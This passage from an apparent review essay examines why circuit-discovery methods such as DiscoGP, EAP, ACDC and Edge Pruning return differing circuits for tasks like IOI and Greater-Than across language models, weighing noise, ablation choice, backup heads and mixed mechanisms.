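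The numbering of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to visit them in one order rather than another. Chen and colleagues changed this order, kept the threshold fixed, and searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small:

| Ablation | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 353 | 90.75% | 174 | 608 |
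| Zero | 2,195 | 87.50% | 302 | 6,951 |

If both rows come from the same number of runs, the published averages imply at least seven runs. With interchange ablation, pairs of circuits must then share at least 230 edges on average, or an IoU of about 0.49 or more. Most pairs of Edge Pruning circuits had an IoU between 0.5 and 0.7, so mask training isn't needed to produce this much variation.

Zero ablation made the circuits six times as large and less alike. The share of all used edges that appeared in every circuit fell from 29% to 4%. Only the ablation changed between the two rows, so zero ablation probably contributes to DiscoGP's low overlap. However, the same threshold may not be equally strict under both ablations, and some of the difference could come from circuit size.

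Edge attribution patching (EAP) has no visiting order either, because it estimates the importance of every edge at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. It then keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges. Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. The resulting circuits overlapped less as $k$ increased. They argue that a method that had found the one mechanism for IOI would return the same circuit whatever the names. But a larger $k$ also brings in lower-scoring edges, whose scores may be nearly tied, so a small change in the scores could replace many of them.

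*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports a broader experiment on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, which varied the prompts, the ablation, the scoring method, the way of combining scores and the pruning. The 330 resulting circuits used 464 different edges. About half of these edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 in at least 30%. According to the paper, only seven appeared in over 80%, but its list of frequencies shows four above 80% and three between 72% and 80%.

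These frequencies imply an average circuit size of about 57 to 116 edges. Even at the lower figure, 330 circuits of randomly chosen edges would have used over 14,000 different edges. The searches therefore kept choosing different edges from the same 1.4% of the graph. The low number of near-universal edges is less informative, because the circuits probably differed in size and smaller circuits leave out lower-ranked edges. Changing the ablation also changes which edges count as important, so we shouldn't treat all 330 circuits as repeated measurements of the same thing.

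### One circuit measured with noise

An edge can matter a lot on one prompt and little on another, so any finite dataset gives only an estimate of its importance. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured this variation by intervening on each edge of GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. EAP's faster estimates were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean.

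Averaging over 200 prompts removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, the uncertainty in the average is about 3.5% of the mean, rising to about 7% if the standard deviation equals the mean. Sampling noise should therefore reorder only edges with similar scores, but in a graph with 32,491 edges, many could have scores that close to the cut-off.

The paper also repeated the search on 100 datasets made by drawing IOI prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. The average IoU in GPT-2 small was 0.67, so two circuits of equal size would share about 80% of their edges. With newly generated IOI prompts, the average IoU was 0.88.

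Combining runs can improve a circuit, as one would expect if different runs had different errors. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the edges selected in at least two of three runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points on a copying task in Pythia models.

DiscoGP's IOI circuits are very different from each other, yet all are almost perfectly accurate. If there were only one correct circuit, runs that missed much of it should perform worse. To explain the differences as noise, one has to assume that most of the edges in each circuit are unnecessary.

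More data would help separate noise from a real choice between equally good circuits, because noise shrinks as the dataset grows, while the choice would remain even with unlimited data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* makes the same distinction and says that its results are consistent with several valid circuits but don't prove that they exist. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on as many as 100,000 IOI prompts, but they report how faithful the circuits were, not how much they overlapped. Comparing circuits from several seeds at 200 and at 100,000 prompts would show whether they converge.

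### Many equally valid circuits

Some searches have found alternative circuits directly, including two DiscoGP circuits for IOI with an IoU of 4.1% and 85 perfect circuits in a toy network. Yavuz exhaustively tested groups of 12 neurons in language models with roughly a billion parameters and also found alternatives. Separate subsets could each change the model's answer, most often when the model favored that answer only slightly.

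In nine of the 13 cases where the preference was stronger, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. This overlap doesn't rule out alternative circuits, because the tests covered only the 12 selected neurons and would have missed an alternative elsewhere in the model. In some cases, 12 neurons were too few to contain two separate subsets that each changed the answer. For a question about *The Lion King*, changing the answer took at least eight neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B.

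Low overlap is evidence for several valid circuits only if each circuit works. The circuits behind the very low IoUs that *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct don't meet this condition. The IOI figure of 0.071 comes from a circuit of nine edges and one of six that share one edge. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of the prompts. The ACDC circuits are much better, but they still get about one IOI prompt in ten wrong.

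If each run found one of a few distinct circuits, the IoUs between pairs of runs should form two groups, high for pairs that found the same circuit and much lower for the rest. The distribution of IoUs between GPT-2 small's circuits from resampled data did sometimes have more than one peak. The paper cautions that a few borderline edges could also produce multiple peaks, since adding or removing even one edge noticeably changes a small circuit's IoU.

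For IOI, the strongest evidence against independent circuits is that removing either circuit in the 4.1% pair reduces the full model to guessing. But this may be because removing either one also removes the 96 edges they share.

### Coexisting circuits and backup heads

Two circuits that work in isolation may have different roles in the intact model. They may coexist, both contributing whenever the model does the task, or one may be a backup that contributes little until the main circuit is damaged. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads for IOI. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and the hydra effect is one form of it.

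In this invented example, circuits A and B add to the score of the correct name:

| Model | A, intact model | B, intact model | B after A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexisting circuits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Main circuit and backup | 4 | 0 | 3 |

In both models, A and B can each do the task alone, so testing them in isolation doesn't show whether B is a backup or a coexisting circuit. That requires measuring what B contributes before anything is removed.

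Chen and colleagues say that their circuits aren't backups, but a circuit search damages the model too. Every training step of a DiscoGP mask runs the model with many edges missing, which could activate a backup that the mask then learns to keep. This could happen even if the main head stays in the circuit. If a backup head is inactive because it reads the main head's output, removing the edge between them might be enough to activate it.

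A simple backup explanation doesn't fit the 4.1% pair either. If B were a backup for A, the model should still do IOI after losing A, unless B depends on edges it shares with A.

One could tell the two cases apart by measuring how much each head in B adds to the correct name's score in the undamaged model, then removing the edges that only A uses and measuring again. Similar contributions before and after would suggest that the circuits coexist, while a rise from nearly zero would suggest that B is a backup.

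### One mechanism, many edge lists

If a signal can reach the output through several routes, two runs may keep different routes and return different edges for the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences between circuits matter, using five Pythia models and a copying task in which the model should continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D.

They filled the prompts with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control that mixed the bands. For each of these five conditions they ran ACDC three times, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits over all the models. The last column in this table is the IoU of random circuits of the same density:

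| Model | Edges kept | IoU, same band | IoU, different bands | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Changing the frequency band lowered the overlap only slightly. Most of the variation was already present between circuits from the same band.

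To find out what the varying edges do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. In the largest model, the common edges alone reached 13.7% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding one condition's unique edges raised accuracy by about 76 percentage points. On average, the gain on the other conditions was 97% as large as the gain on the condition the edges came from. Adding the same number of random edges had very little effect.

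The five added sets have no edges in common, because each contains only edges found in a single condition. Yet each set improves the circuit about equally for every kind of word, so one can replace another. None of them is necessary, since in the four larger models the edges shared by most conditions recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance without them. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the single-condition edges largely to noise in the search, and only 1% to 2% of these edges were stable across the three runs. On this task, the search seems to find a core that works for every kind of word, plus extra edges that vary by chance and aren't specialised for any of them.

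As a control, the researchers also checked that the tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised word after another. Using direct ablations, they confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, so the circuits in those models differed in function as well as in their edges.

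The experiment's main tests used interchange ablation. With zero ablation, accuracy fell to near chance in the two largest models. The experiment therefore doesn't show that DiscoGP circuits, which have to work with everything else set to zero, are interchangeable in the same way.

Transfer between bands was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but those found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, which probably explains the difference. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and transfer was better in the opposite direction in four of the five models.

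A more general objection is that describing two circuits more coarsely can always make them look alike. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured what is lost by doing this. They made a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on each of six tasks by keeping the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts. They did this once with whole heads and MLPs as the parts and once with single MLP neurons.

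Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across a task's prompts. Under EAP-IG, parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. But the circuits were not very specific to their task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

Single neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's neurons, but the recurring neurons made up only 3.9% of a typical prompt's circuit. Yavuz similarly found that neurons selected for one two-step question had much weaker effects on other questions.

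Coarse circuits can agree almost automatically. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs, and a circuit with 10% of the model's parts has 23. Two circuits made up only of MLPs would therefore share at least 20 of them, whatever the tasks. The EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma 2 models come close to this, since over 90% of their parts were MLPs.

Changing the scoring method changed the circuits more than changing the task did. Circuits from EAP-IG and RelP, another gradient-based method, had an average IoU of 0.23 on the same task, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an IoU of 0.56. Repeatable results from one method can therefore partly reflect which components that method tends to score highly.

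The finding that DiscoGP circuits share more nodes than edges is weak evidence for a common mechanism. Testing them on new prompts, such as Wang and colleagues' IOI prompts in which both names appear twice, would be more informative. If some of the 20 circuits handled these prompts and others failed, they would be using different mechanisms even though they all do well on ordinary IOI. If they all succeeded or failed on the same prompts, one could swap internal signals between two circuits and check whether each still gave the right answer.

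### Several mechanisms in one task

A dataset can also contain prompts that the model handles in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first created this situation on purpose by mixing two tasks. One was addition, and the other was entity binding, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A score of 1 means that a circuit recovers the model's full preference for the right answer:

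| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mix of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 98% appear in at least one of the two separate circuits, which shows that it combines two mechanisms. This isn't visible in its scores, because it does at least as well on each task as the separate circuits.

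Rai and colleagues then looked for the same effect within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task, such as IOI with two or three people, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. In 136 comparisons across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one in 86, and neither in 7. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants had circuits that transferred in both directions.

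Edge overlap was again a poor guide to function. The median IoU was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. It was lower, at 0.45, for the seven pairs that didn't transfer at all.

These counts may overstate the number of separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure when the score fell by more than resampling the test prompts would explain. That threshold doesn't account for the variation from repeating the search, which was most of the variation in the Pythia experiment. Even a second circuit found on the same variant might sometimes have failed the test.

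The boundary between two mechanisms can also be unclear. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Both the scores and the edge overlap fell gradually as the positions moved further apart.

Rai and colleagues looked for boundaries without using the variant labels by grouping prompts with similar edge scores and searching for a circuit in each group. In four of the seven pairs that hadn't transferred at all, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

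Mixed mechanisms explain why circuits change with the prompts better than they explain why circuits change with the seed. If IOI needed one mechanism for some prompts and another for the rest, a circuit with only one of them should fail on part of the dataset, but DiscoGP's IOI circuits average 99.95% accuracy across seeds. The mixing experiment suggests that a search on a mixed task tends to return one circuit with both mechanisms, which would not by itself make the circuits differ between seeds.

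Greater-Than is further evidence against this explanation. Its prompts all follow one sentence pattern, yet most pairs of Edge Pruning circuits for it had an IoU between 0.5 and 0.7, as for IOI. The model could still handle different years in different ways, though. For IOI, one could repeat the 12-seed experiment on prompts from a single template. Bhaskar and colleagues have already published training settings for such prompts. If the circuits varied as much as before, a mixture of templates couldn't be the main cause of the variation.
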